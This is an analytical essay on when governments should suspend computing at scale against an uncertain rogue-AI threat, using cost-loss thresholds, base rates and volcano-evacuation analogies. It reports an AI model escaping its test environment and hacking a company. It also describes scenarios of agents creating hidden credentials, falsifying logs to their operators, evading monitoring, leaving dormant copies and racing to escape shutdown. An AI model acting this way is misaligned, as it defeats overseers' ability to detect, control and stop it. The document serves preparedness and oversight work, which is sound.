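# Deciding whether to suspend computing on a mass scale when an AI threat is uncertain

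## What a mass suspension is and why it must be decided in doubt

A mass compute suspension is an ordered or agreed stop to large amounts of computing across many sites or customers, intended to be temporary. A government might consider one if it suspected that an AI system had escaped human control and was running on machines that someone could still switch off. The idea gained new attention in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, and two members of the US Congress responded with a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

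The decision is awkward because the machines usually do other work too, some of which people's lives depend on. Whoever decides will probably also have to do so before anyone can show that the threat is real.

### Measures that look similar

People use "kill switch" for several things, most of them much narrower than a mass suspension. One is the withdrawal of particular models. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable, two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that Anthropic could not tell American users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, soon described the US power to shut off models as an investment risk for Canadian provinces. But the order concerned access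 to two models, not the machines they ran on. Nobody claimed that a model had escaped human control, and the stated fear was that hackers would use Mythos to find security holes.

Closing one facility stops everything in that building but leaves any copies of the system elsewhere running. Cutting network links isolates machines, but they can go on computing. Cutting mains power may not stop them either, because large data centres keep their own back-up supply. A US emergency order of October 2026 relies on that supply, authorising a power distributor to direct large customers onto back-up power if the grid runs short (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). New York's one-year pause of July 2026 is even further from a mass suspension, since it applies to new large data-centre projects and leaves running computers alone (Digital Journal, 2026,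 *NY pauses new large data center projects for one year*).

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, ranks such measures by severity. The mildest are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The intermediate class includes shutting down networks and denying a system the computing it runs on, so a mass compute suspension belongs there. The most severe class is shutting down power and industrial production, which Gruetzemacher reserves for cases where a government would accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. A power cut also stops equipment unrelated to computing, such as life support.

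### Why the machines are shared

Nearly all AI systems now run in data centres that belong to a third party, according to Mondaq. They usually run in a cloud region, a group of data centres that a provider operates in one area and rents to many customers at once.

Suppose a hospital group keeps its patient records and scans in a cloud region. A software firm rents capacity in the same buildings for several thousand AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. Both customers depend on the same network equipment and power supply. If the agents misbehave and the provider knows which account they run under, it can stop that account without affecting the hospital. If the agents have got into other accounts, or the provider knows only that the trouble comes from somewhere in the region, it has to stop more of the region, and the doctors lose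 access to their records.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario that shows how the narrow option can disappear. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account. There is no complete list of what it can access. In a case like this, a hospital is no longer just a bystander on the same servers, because the agent has entered its systems.

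Businesses also depend on the AI models themselves. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight, and that using a kill switch too aggressively or without clear standards could itself cause economic harm.

### Loss of control and the ladder of responses

The condition that would justify a suspension is called loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues adopt this wording and add that when a human operator misuses a system or a system fails in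 an ordinary way, there is an owner whom the authorities can order to act, but in a loss of control there may not be one.

Other definitions are stricter. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Gruetzemacher follows, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it be "either extremely costly or impossible". Nobody can know that on the first day of an incident. RAND's wording can fit an incident while it is still small, so it is more practical for a decision that has to be made early, but it also makes it easier to declare an emergency over something minor.

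Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control system in six escalating steps. Cutting electrical power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Measure | Who acts | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the system | The system conceals its activity, or no one is watching closely enough |
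| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; cancelling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
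| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, firms renting out data-centre space | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Back-up power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computing abroad |

There is already some evidence for the early failures. Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents under test may be able to evade monitoring, and say that agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. For failures at the other end of the ladder, they point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on back-up power. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly,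 and that if companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court.

The ladder deals with one system running in an identifiable place and has no separate step for a mass suspension, which amounts to taking step 4 at many facilities at once, perhaps followed by steps 5 and 6. This multiplies the weakness listed at step 4. If the order goes to forty operators, any of them might refuse it or fail to answer the telephone. The case for a mass suspension arises when officials believe that a system is loose but don't know which buildings it is in.

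The ladder also assumes an opponent that adapts. Gruetzemacher distinguishes this adversarial loss of control from an accidental one, in which many automated systems interact faster than people can supervise and the trouble ends once someone disconnects them from each other. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that trip early and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. A short suspension could work well against an accident but might achieve very little against an adversary, and officials may not know at first which they face.

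### Contained and spread systems

While an AI system stays inside known data centres, stopping it is a fairly simple engineering task. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes a working example, the Control Room that OpenAI announced in November 2026 for its research infrastructure. Every job has an ID number. Before the software that runs the model produces any output for a job, it checks with a central service whether that job still has permission. When a person or a monitoring program marks the job as stopped, the service refuses the next check and the output ends within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system stores permissions to handle the volume of requests.

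All of this depends on the model running on software that checks for permission, and a copy on someone else's server would run without that check. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call shutting down AI systems confined to data centres relatively straightforward, but say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. Finding the machines might be effectively impossible. The options they list for further research are cutting parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using pervasive cyber weapons. These are very different from temporarily stopping some cloud services.

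Between these two conditions the question is one of speed. Colgan and colleagues concede in a footnote that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Put as a rule, with *m* for the time the system needs to move, *d* for the time to detect it and *o* for the time to order the stop, a shutdown has a chance only if

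*m* > *d* + *o*.

Even this is optimistic, because it leaves out the time operators need to carry out the order. OpenAI's 35 seconds applies only to that last stage and doesn't reduce the time needed to detect a threat or decide whether to act. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

Moving may not take much computing, either, because running a finished model takes far less than training it. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that could host a runaway copy are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. A Californian government report of November 2026 acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

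Spread also makes a suspension harder to end. Gruetzemacher points out that a contained adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the restrictions relax. Lifting the suspension before removing the threat would then leave people facing the same threat again, in addition to the losses the suspension had already caused.

### False alarms and misses

The decision can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a suspension, or a warning calling for one, when no threat justified it. A miss is a real threat that people acted on too late or not at all.

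A suspension can be a false alarm even when an AI system really has misbehaved, if one company could have dealt with the problem in an afternoon. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the term "deviation" for incidents that cause some harm but are relatively easy to contain. They distinguish these from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. They argue that without a shared definition, people are more likely both to raise false alarms over minor events and to overlook the early signs of serious ones. A suspension can also be a miss if it is ordered after the system has spread beyond reach, in which case society suffers both the disruption of the suspension and the harm from the system.

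Better information would reduce both errors, but little of it is likely to arrive in time. One reason is that the cause of the trouble may be unknown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which about fifty people, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. The exercises opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure controls that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and had no known culprit. The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and call for an assertive response, while a rogue AI agent would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both.

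The participants found some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, and one of these "no-regret" options was to isolate data centres that might be compromised. That label seems too generous, because the participants also said they did not know what secondary effects their emergency measures would have on the economy and society. In every exercise, they also questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the robots, vehicles and control systems under attack. A two-hour game with a scenario written in advance cannot show how likely such an attack is, but it is decent evidence that experienced officials would first want to know who was responsible.

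A capable system may also hide what it is doing. In the scenario of Colgan and colleagues, the agent feeds its own operator falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The early steps of a response can fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because monitoring is compromised, or because people don't agree that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues add that these failures need not be independent, since an adversarial system would try to cause them together. If that is right, monitoring that shows nothing wrong is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a burst pipe or a failing bank. Somani and colleagues raise a more ordinary difficulty. Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited independent checking, and models may behave differently in tests than in use.

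Finally, decision-makers have very little experience to go on. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* summarises three exercises in which participants likewise debated when AI-enabled attacks turn from a routine problem into a national crisis.

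As far as published news shows, nobody had carried out a mass suspension against an AI threat by late November 2026. The nearest case, the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, was a different measure taken for a different reason. The Californian report proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt to a dangerous model, but its recommendations are not binding and the state does not yet have that power, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Evidence on how such decisions turn out therefore has to come largely from other fields, such as volcano evacuations, storm warnings, disease control and deliberate power cuts. Officials in those fields also interrupt ordinary life on uncertain forecasts, but an AI, unlike a volcano, might falsify the data used to judge the threat.

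## How probable the threat must be before stopping is worth it

Weather forecasters have studied this kind of decision for about a century. A fruit grower who hears that frost is possible can pay to protect the trees, or save the money and risk the crop. By the time frost is certain, it may be too late to act. The usual way to decide is the cost-loss rule, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. The rule gives the action threshold, the probability above which acting costs less, on average, than not acting.

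### The cost-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of protection, *L* the loss if the event happens and nobody has prepared, and *p* the probability of the event. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so protection that works completely is worth buying when *C* is less than *pL*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane.

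A mass compute suspension would probably not prevent the whole loss, because some of the harm may already have happened or some copies of the system may be out of reach. Let *e* be the containment effectiveness, the share of the loss that a suspension would prevent if the threat were real. Suspending then costs *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* on average, and this is less than *pL* when

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) get the same result in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* by splitting the loss into a part that protection can prevent and a part that it can't. The unpreventable part is the same whatever anyone decides, so it cancels out of the calculation.

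Suppose, using invented numbers, that a suspension would cost $30 billion and prevent half of a threatened $3 trillion loss. The threshold is then 30/(0.5 × 3,000), or 2%. If the probability of the threat is 5%, doing nothing costs $150 billion on average. Suspending costs $105 billion on average, of which $30 billion is the suspension itself and $75 billion is harm it fails to prevent. If the probability is 1%, doing nothing is cheaper, at $30 billion compared with $45 billion.

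The threshold is very sensitive to *e*. With the same cost and loss, a suspension that prevented 90% of the harm would be worth ordering if the threat's probability were above about 1.1%, while one that prevented 10% would need a probability above 10%. Even if the threat were certain, a suspension that prevented only 1% would no more than break even. So the case for a suspension can be weaker when a system has already spread beyond the data centres than when it is probably still inside them, even though a system that has spread is more dangerous.

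People in ordinary business act on odds similar to a 2% threshold. Richardson lists published ratios of cost to loss of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The comparison is limited because a road authority decides many times each winter and its mistakes average out, whereas a government might order one mass suspension in a decade.

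Each of Richardson's forecast users decides based on their own costs, so one can protect at a 5% probability while a neighbour waits for 40%. But a mass suspension applies one order to a hospital, a bank and a video-game company. The government has to set a single threshold by adding up all their costs, and that threshold may suit hardly any of them.

### Why most alarms would be false

The *p* in the rule is the probability that the threat is real given everything officials know, including that an alarm has gone off. People can easily confuse this with the detector's accuracy. Suppose one check in 1,000 concerns a real threat, and the detector catches 90% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In 100,000 checks, it flags 90 of the 100 real threats and 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 (about 8%) are true.

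About eleven alarms in twelve would therefore be false. With the costs in the example, officials should still suspend every time, because the 8% chance that an alarm is real is well above the 2% needed to justify suspending. Twelve suspensions cost $360 billion, and the one that stops a real threat prevents $1.5 trillion of damage. If the detector doesn't raise an alarm, the chance of a real threat is only about 1 in 10,000 and the machines can stay on, provided the AI system has not tampered with the detector.

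All this depends on the base rate, the one figure nobody has. If one check in 10,000 concerned a real threat, the same detector's alarm would be correct less than 1% of the time, and suspending would do more harm than it prevented. Suspending becomes worthwhile only when the base rate is above about 1 in 4,400. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, observe that philosophers usually discuss how much evidence is enough by weighing the two kinds of error, and so tend to overlook base rates. They argue that nobody can set a threshold properly without knowing the base rate.

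Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition. Write *H* for the share of real events that a warning system catches, *F* for the share of harmless cases it flags, *s* for the base rate and *r* for the action threshold. Following the warnings is cheaper than never acting only if

*H*/*F* > [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *s*)/*s*].

With a threshold of 2% and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the right-hand side is about 20. The detector in the example passes, because its ratio is 90. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the right-hand side rises to about 204 and the detector fails. Stephenson adds that *H* typically shrinks towards zero as events become more extreme, because forecasts are worse at predicting the rarest cases. A detector that caught 90% of ordinary AI misbehaviour might catch a much smaller share of the incidents that would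 justify a mass suspension.

How often anyone checks also matters. With one check a week, the detector in the example would cause a suspension about every 21 months, but a suspension would meet a real threat only about once every 21 years on average. Most of the suspensions people experienced would be false alarms, so they might stop complying, which would reduce *e* and raise the threshold. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes such a decline in trust in its valuation of weather forecasts, but the simple rule leaves it out.

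### Where to set the alarm

Officials who don't want to be wrong eleven times in twelve can demand stronger evidence before they act, but they will then miss more real threats. Signal detection theory explains this tradeoff. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the theory to radar research during and after the Second World War. Psychologists and doctors later adopted it.

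Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the trade-off in choosing a cut-off with the example of eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Wherever a doctor puts the cut-off in that range, some healthy people will be above it or some sick people below it, and usually both. If the doctor lowers it, the test will detect more disease but also frighten more healthy people.

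In their breast cancer example, doctors who follow up every case in which the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly call back 20 of 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might catch 95 cancers and call back 50 healthy women. The accuracy of the test stays the same. Whether finding 15 more of every 100 cancers is worth 30 more false alarms per 100 healthy women depends on the consequences of missed cancers and false alarms, and on how many of the women tested have cancer.

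Better evidence makes real threats easier to distinguish from false alarms, so fewer cases are doubtful. This can reduce unnecessary shutdowns and missed threats at the same time. For an AI threat, such evidence might come from activity logs that the suspect system cannot alter, or from a second monitoring system that does not share the first one's weaknesses.

Kaivanto and Steel calculate the error rates at three alarm levels for a test they describe as fairly good at telling the two groups apart. The table applies these rates to the running example, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

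| Alarm level | Real threats caught | Harmless cases flagged | False alarms in 1,000 checks | Average result over 1,000 checks, compared with never suspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 31% | 1% | about 10 | gain of $0.16 trillion |
| Middle | 84% | 16% | about 160 | loss of $3.6 trillion |
| Lenient | 99% | 69% | about 690 | loss of $19 trillion |

The middle level catches most real threats, but it stops the machines so often that never suspending would cost far less. The strict level is very close to the best setting for this test, yet it still misses more than two-thirds of real threats. The detector described earlier flags the same 1% of harmless cases as the strict level, but it catches 90% of real threats and would save about $1 trillion over 1,000 checks. Adjusting the alarm level can't make the weaker test perform as well as that detector, so if AI monitoring is closer to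 the weaker test, improving it would be worth much more than arguing about where to set the alarm.

A government may care less about its average loss than about avoiding a ruinous one. Stephenson simulates a month of daily warnings about a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as the precaution. The average loss is lowest when the forecaster wrongly flags 8% of harmless days, but losses in the worst 1% of months are lowest when the forecaster wrongly flags 23%. Accepting the extra false alarms raises the share of hazards caught from a little under half to about three-quarters.

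Richardson makes a similar point that risk-averse users will protect themselves at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. This is a fair argument for suspending computing at a probability somewhat below 2% in the example. But Stephenson's figures should not be applied to AI, because the calculation assumes that each day's hazard is independent of the last, and an AI system that has escaped once may be more likely to escape again.

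### Thresholds for evacuating a volcano

Volcanologists have applied the rule to evacuating cities, which is much closer to a mass suspension because it is expensive, disrupts everyone in the area and often turns out to have been unnecessary. *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (Woo, 2008) derives criteria that depend on the proportion of evacuees whose lives the order would save. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) calculates figures for Mount Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, two volcanic areas near Naples.

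Their probability threshold for evacuating is (*R*/*V*)/*E*, where *R* is the average economic loss per evacuee, *V* is what the authorities are willing to pay to save a life, and *E* is the share of evacuees whom evacuation would save if the volcano erupted. The number of people cancels out because the costs and the lives saved are both proportional to it.

Marzocchi and Woo estimated *V* from the €30,000 that the authorities had already offered families in the most dangerous zone around Vesuvius to move away, which comes to about €8,600 a person. A long-term resident has about a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implies a value of about €860,000 per life saved, which they round down to a minimum of €800,000. They put the cost of a three-month evacuation at about €8,000 a person, so *R*/*V* is 0.01.

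To estimate *E*, Marzocchi and Woo used simulations of pyroclastic flows, the fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that cause many of the deaths in eruptions. One flow would cover 10 to 20% of the area around Vesuvius. Some residents would also refuse to leave or get stuck in traffic, so an evacuation order wouldn't save them. Marzocchi and Woo set *E* at 10%, which makes the threshold for evacuating a 10% probability of an eruption.

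At Campi Flegrei nobody knows where the next vent will open, so the map is divided into one-kilometre squares and each is considered separately. A flow that reaches a square kills nearly everyone there, so *E* is about 1 and the threshold for evacuation falls to 1%. The value of a life and the cost of moving someone are the same as at Vesuvius, but the threshold is ten times lower because the evacuation order no longer covers large numbers of people whom the flow would have missed.

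Knowing where a system is running can justify a suspension on much weaker evidence that the system is dangerous. Suppose the $30 billion in the running example is the cost of stopping forty similar facilities, and investigators then narrow the suspicion to four of them. If stopping the four would prevent as much harm as stopping all forty, the cost falls to $3 billion, and the probability needed to justify stopping falls from 2% to 0.2%.

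Marzocchi and Woo also show that some evacuations can never be worth ordering in advance. Only an exceptionally large eruption would reach the outer zone around Vesuvius, so even if scientists were certain of an eruption, the chance of it reaching that zone would be at most about 10%. Evacuating the zone would make sense only if more than a tenth of its residents would owe their lives to the order, which Marzocchi and Woo think unlikely. A data centre with only a remote connection to the suspect system could be in the same position.

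The Vesuvius evacuation study describes many of its figures as illustrative and says the Italian civil protection authorities might need to revise them substantially. Even so, far more evidence is available about Vesuvius than about an AI threat. Vesuvius has had three large eruptions in 2,000 years, which gives a rough base rate, and physicists can simulate where the flows would go. Preparing to evacuate also doesn't affect the eruption, whereas an AI system might speed up its escape if it detected preparations for a shutdown.

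The volcano practice that carries over best is setting the rules early. Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, note that a few individuals usually make the decision subjectively, with little quantitative support. They propose fixing the rules while the volcano is quiet, so that others can examine them first and the scientists are under less pressure in the emergency. Governments could do the same for a suspension long before they had a good estimate of *p*. One group could estimate the probability and another could decide what a life or a day of lost computing is worth.

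That division of work would also help with a habit Marzocchi and Woo describe in their 2009 paper. A scientist, asking whether the claim is well established, may regard a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow as much too low to call an evacuation. Someone living in its path wants to know whether to leave, and may find 5% intolerably high.

### When the probability is a guess

The most obvious objection to this reasoning is that nobody knows *p*. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days and correct them. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which half of a set of computer forecasts predict an event that happens only 40% of the time, so forecasters learn to say 40%. There is no record of mass AI emergencies against which to correct an expert's estimate, so the right figure when an expert says 5% might be 0.5% or 30%.

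A partial answer is to work with ranges. *Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes* gives a best estimate of the probability of an eruption at Campi Flegrei and a range around it. Officials can often act on a range without settling on an exact figure. If experts put the probability of an AI threat between 5% and 30%, for example, the whole range is above the 2% threshold for stopping. A range of 0.1% to 0.5% would also be enough to decide, since all of it is below the threshold.

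The decision is harder when experts' estimates range from, say, 0.5% to 10%. Officials can then compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suspending wastes $22.5 billion on average if the true probability is 0.5%, while failing to suspend costs an extra $120 billion on average if it is 10%. This comparison favours suspending, unless most of the estimates are near the bottom of the range. A few more hours of investigation could also be most valuable in this situation, if the system isn't spreading in the meantime.

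The threshold is uncertain too. Suppose a suspension might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, the loss might be $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and containment might prevent 20% to 80% of that loss. The threshold could then be anywhere from about 0.1% to 50%. With inputs that vague, officials could justify almost any decision. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* recommends judging a detector over a limited range of thresholds when people can agree on the limits, but here the limits are too far apart for that to help much.

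The rule still helps people find out what they disagree about. If one adviser wants to suspend and another doesn't, they can each write down four numbers. They may find that they agree about the danger and differ only over whether switching off the machines would stop it. An engineer may be able to look into that within an hour, which is probably too little time to settle a general argument about caution.

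### Deaths and other losses without a price

The rule works only if *C* and *L* are in the same units, and some losses aren't measured in dollars. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, giving loss of life as an example. Palmer and Richardson accept that the losses in a disaster include human suffering, but argue that anyone who wants a quantitative answer has to assign those losses a number.

One way to avoid putting a price on a life is to compare deaths with deaths. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a suspension would probably kill 200 people through delayed medical care, and that the threat, if real, would kill 100,000, half of whom a suspension could save. Counting only deaths, suspending is worth it if the probability that the threat is real is above 200/50,000, or 0.4%. The choice would still be uncomfortable, because the 200 would mostly be different people from those the suspension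 saved, and they would die because of something the government did.

Marzocchi and Woo mention that safety authorities limit the danger any one group, such as miners, has to bear, even when the wider economy gains from it. A government could likewise refuse to cut off intensive-care units, whatever the result of the calculation, and design the suspension to keep them running. The calculation would then apply only to the remaining computing.

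Richardson describes another method, which uses the decision-maker's preferences instead of monetary values. The best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The decision-maker compares a certain suspension with a gamble that brings either no loss or the full catastrophe, and states the chance of catastrophe at which the two seem equally bad. If a suspension would prevent all the harm, that chance is the action threshold. A minister who answers "about 3%" has set a threshold without putting a monetary value on any outcome, although there is little reason to expect a consistent answer from someone who has never faced the choice.

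A decision about suspension implies a value for the threatened loss even if officials refuse to state one. Kaivanto and Steel point out that people can work backwards from a threshold to the values behind it, much as Marzocchi and Woo did with the payments to families near Vesuvius. If officials decline a $30 billion suspension at a probability of 5%, believing that it would prevent half the harm, they are valuing the threatened loss at less than $1.2 trillion, and seeing that figure might change their minds.

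### Vast losses and tiny probabilities

The rule gives strange results when the loss is large enough. Valuing eight billion lives at €800,000 each puts the loss at €6,400 trillion. If a euro counts as a dollar and a suspension would prevent half of that loss, a $30 billion suspension is worth ordering at a probability of about 1 in 100,000. It is hard to say that an anonymous tip about a rogue AI is less likely to be true than that. If officials ordered a suspension for one such tip each week, the suspensions would cost about $1.6 trillion a year.

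The same difficulty arises in a philosophical thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger offers a passer-by an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to keep his promise, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet on average.

There are several good reasons to resist this reasoning for a suspension before giving up the rule. The threshold depends on *eL*, the loss that the suspension would actually prevent, and a system able to kill everyone would probably be hard to stop by switching off data centres for a few days. If the suspension prevented one part in 10,000 of that €6,400 trillion instead of half, the threshold would rise back to nearly 5%. Suspensions also carry their own small chances of disaster, which have to be counted if a 1 in 100,000 chance is counted in favour of suspending.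 They might disable defences against an attack, and an attacker might have sent the tip for that purpose.

A rumour also matters only if it is evidence of a threat. If anonymous tips arrive just as often when there is no threat as when there is one, a tip doesn't change the probability. If that probability was already above the threshold, the rule would have required officials to suspend computing before the tip came and to keep it suspended afterwards. Few people would accept that, which suggests that the calculation uses the wrong figure for the loss or for the effectiveness of containment, or that average loss is a poor guide in such extreme cases.

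A different approach is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires governments to act against a serious danger without waiting for proof. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised this version because both acting and not acting can be dangerous, so the principle can forbid both. He has defended a narrower principle for catastrophes, particularly where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. One form of it is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad.

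In the running example, the worst result is a loss of $1.53 trillion if officials suspend computing and $3 trillion if they don't, so that principle favours suspending. Critics object that it gives the same answer whether the chance of a real threat is one in ten or one in a billion. The answer also depends on who lists the worst cases. If someone adds that a suspension might cripple air defences during a war, the same principle could rule it out. The principle makes more sense as a reason to lean towards suspending when the range of probabilities straddles the threshold than as a replacement for the threshold.

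Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some floor, such as one in a million. This would defeat the mugger's argument, but the floor is arbitrary, and a large risk can easily be divided into parts that each fall below it. If 10,000 AI systems each had a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe, each would fall below the floor, but their combined risk would be about one in 200. A floor would therefore have to apply to the combined risk from all the systems under suspicion over a period such as a year.

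A threshold can also be too low to be useful. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance for an event that has never happened. If the threshold lies between the two, the estimate depends on the assessor's temperament. A government would do better to set a minimum threshold in advance, no lower than the smallest probabilities its assessors have shown they can tell apart on questions whose answers later became known.

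## The value of waiting and the danger of delay

Officials who receive an alarm can investigate for a few more hours or days before deciding whether to suspend computing. By then they will know more, but the threat may have spread. The cost-loss rule leaves out the option to wait, and including it can change the decision.

### Stopping now or looking for another day

In the running example, a suspension costs $30 billion and would prevent half of a $3 trillion loss, and an alarm has an 8.3% chance of being real. Suppose investigators have a test that would determine in a day whether the alarm is real.

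If officials wait a day and the alarm proves false, they save the $30 billion a suspension would cost. The chance of that is 91.7%, so waiting saves about $27.5 billion on average. But if the threat is real, a suspension tomorrow may prevent less of the $3 trillion loss than one today. Each percentage point less adds $30 billion to the damage, or about $2.5 billion on average, given the 8.3% chance that the threat is real. Waiting therefore costs less only if the share prevented falls by less than about 11 points (27.5/2.5), which means a suspension tomorrow must still prevent more than about 39% of the loss.

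If the probability is 3%, waiting is worth slightly more, $29.1 billion, and each percentage point of effectiveness lost costs only $0.9 billion. Waiting then costs less as long as effectiveness falls by less than about 32 points, which leaves it above about 18%.

In the notation of the cost-loss rule, with *e* for effectiveness today and *e*₁ for effectiveness after the test, stopping now costs *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Waiting costs *p*[*C* + (1 − *e*₁)*L*], because officials then pay for a suspension only if the threat is real. Waiting is cheaper when

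*e* − *e*₁ < *C*(1 − *p*)/(*pL*).

The same formula gives the probability above which officials should stop at once instead of waiting for the result.

| Effectiveness lost during the day | Stop now if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% |
| 5 points | 17% |
| 12 points | 8% |
| 24 points | 4% |
| 40 points | 2.4% |

If the threat is barely spreading, officials can wait a day for a conclusive test even when the threat is fairly likely to be real. If it is spreading fast, the probability that justifies suspending immediately falls almost to the 2% that applied when officials had only one chance to decide. A test can also be worth running when the probability is too low to justify a suspension. At 1%, officials shouldn't suspend computing yet, but a test that confirmed the threat would let them act while they could still prevent some of the harm.

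Few real tests would be so conclusive. If there is only an even chance of a result by tomorrow, and officials would suspend anyway without one, the loss they can accept at 8.3% falls by half, from 11 points to about 5.5. A test that always gave a result by tomorrow but wrongly cleared one real threat in ten would reduce it from 11 points to about 7. Wrongly clearing a threat is the more worrying weakness for AI, because a system that can falsify its logs might also falsify the test.

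Waiting can also become a habit. Suppose investigators promise a test result by the next day, four days in a row, and never get one, while the effectiveness of a suspension drops from 50% to 30%. Each day's wait may have looked reasonable when it began. But four failures are evidence that the test is less likely to work than the investigators said, and the threat must now be at least 3.3% likely to justify a suspension, up from 2%. Officials can guard against this by writing down, before the first wait, how long they will give the test and what they will do if it produces no result by then.

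### When neither choice can be undone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar decision in 1974, about whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. An owner who waits a year can still develop the area, but can't restore it after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that leaving it alone therefore has an extra value, which is missed by comparing the average benefits of the two choices. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value in the version Arrow and Fisher described. It comes from being able to use information that arrives later, so it exists even for people who don't dislike risk.

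The running example also has an option value. If officials had to make a final decision today, their best choice would be to suspend computing, at an average cost of about $155 billion. If they could wait for a conclusive test and lose only 5 points of effectiveness, the average cost would fall to about $139 billion, so the option to wait would be worth roughly $15 billion. If they would lose 20 points, waiting would cost about $177 billion and the option would be worth nothing.

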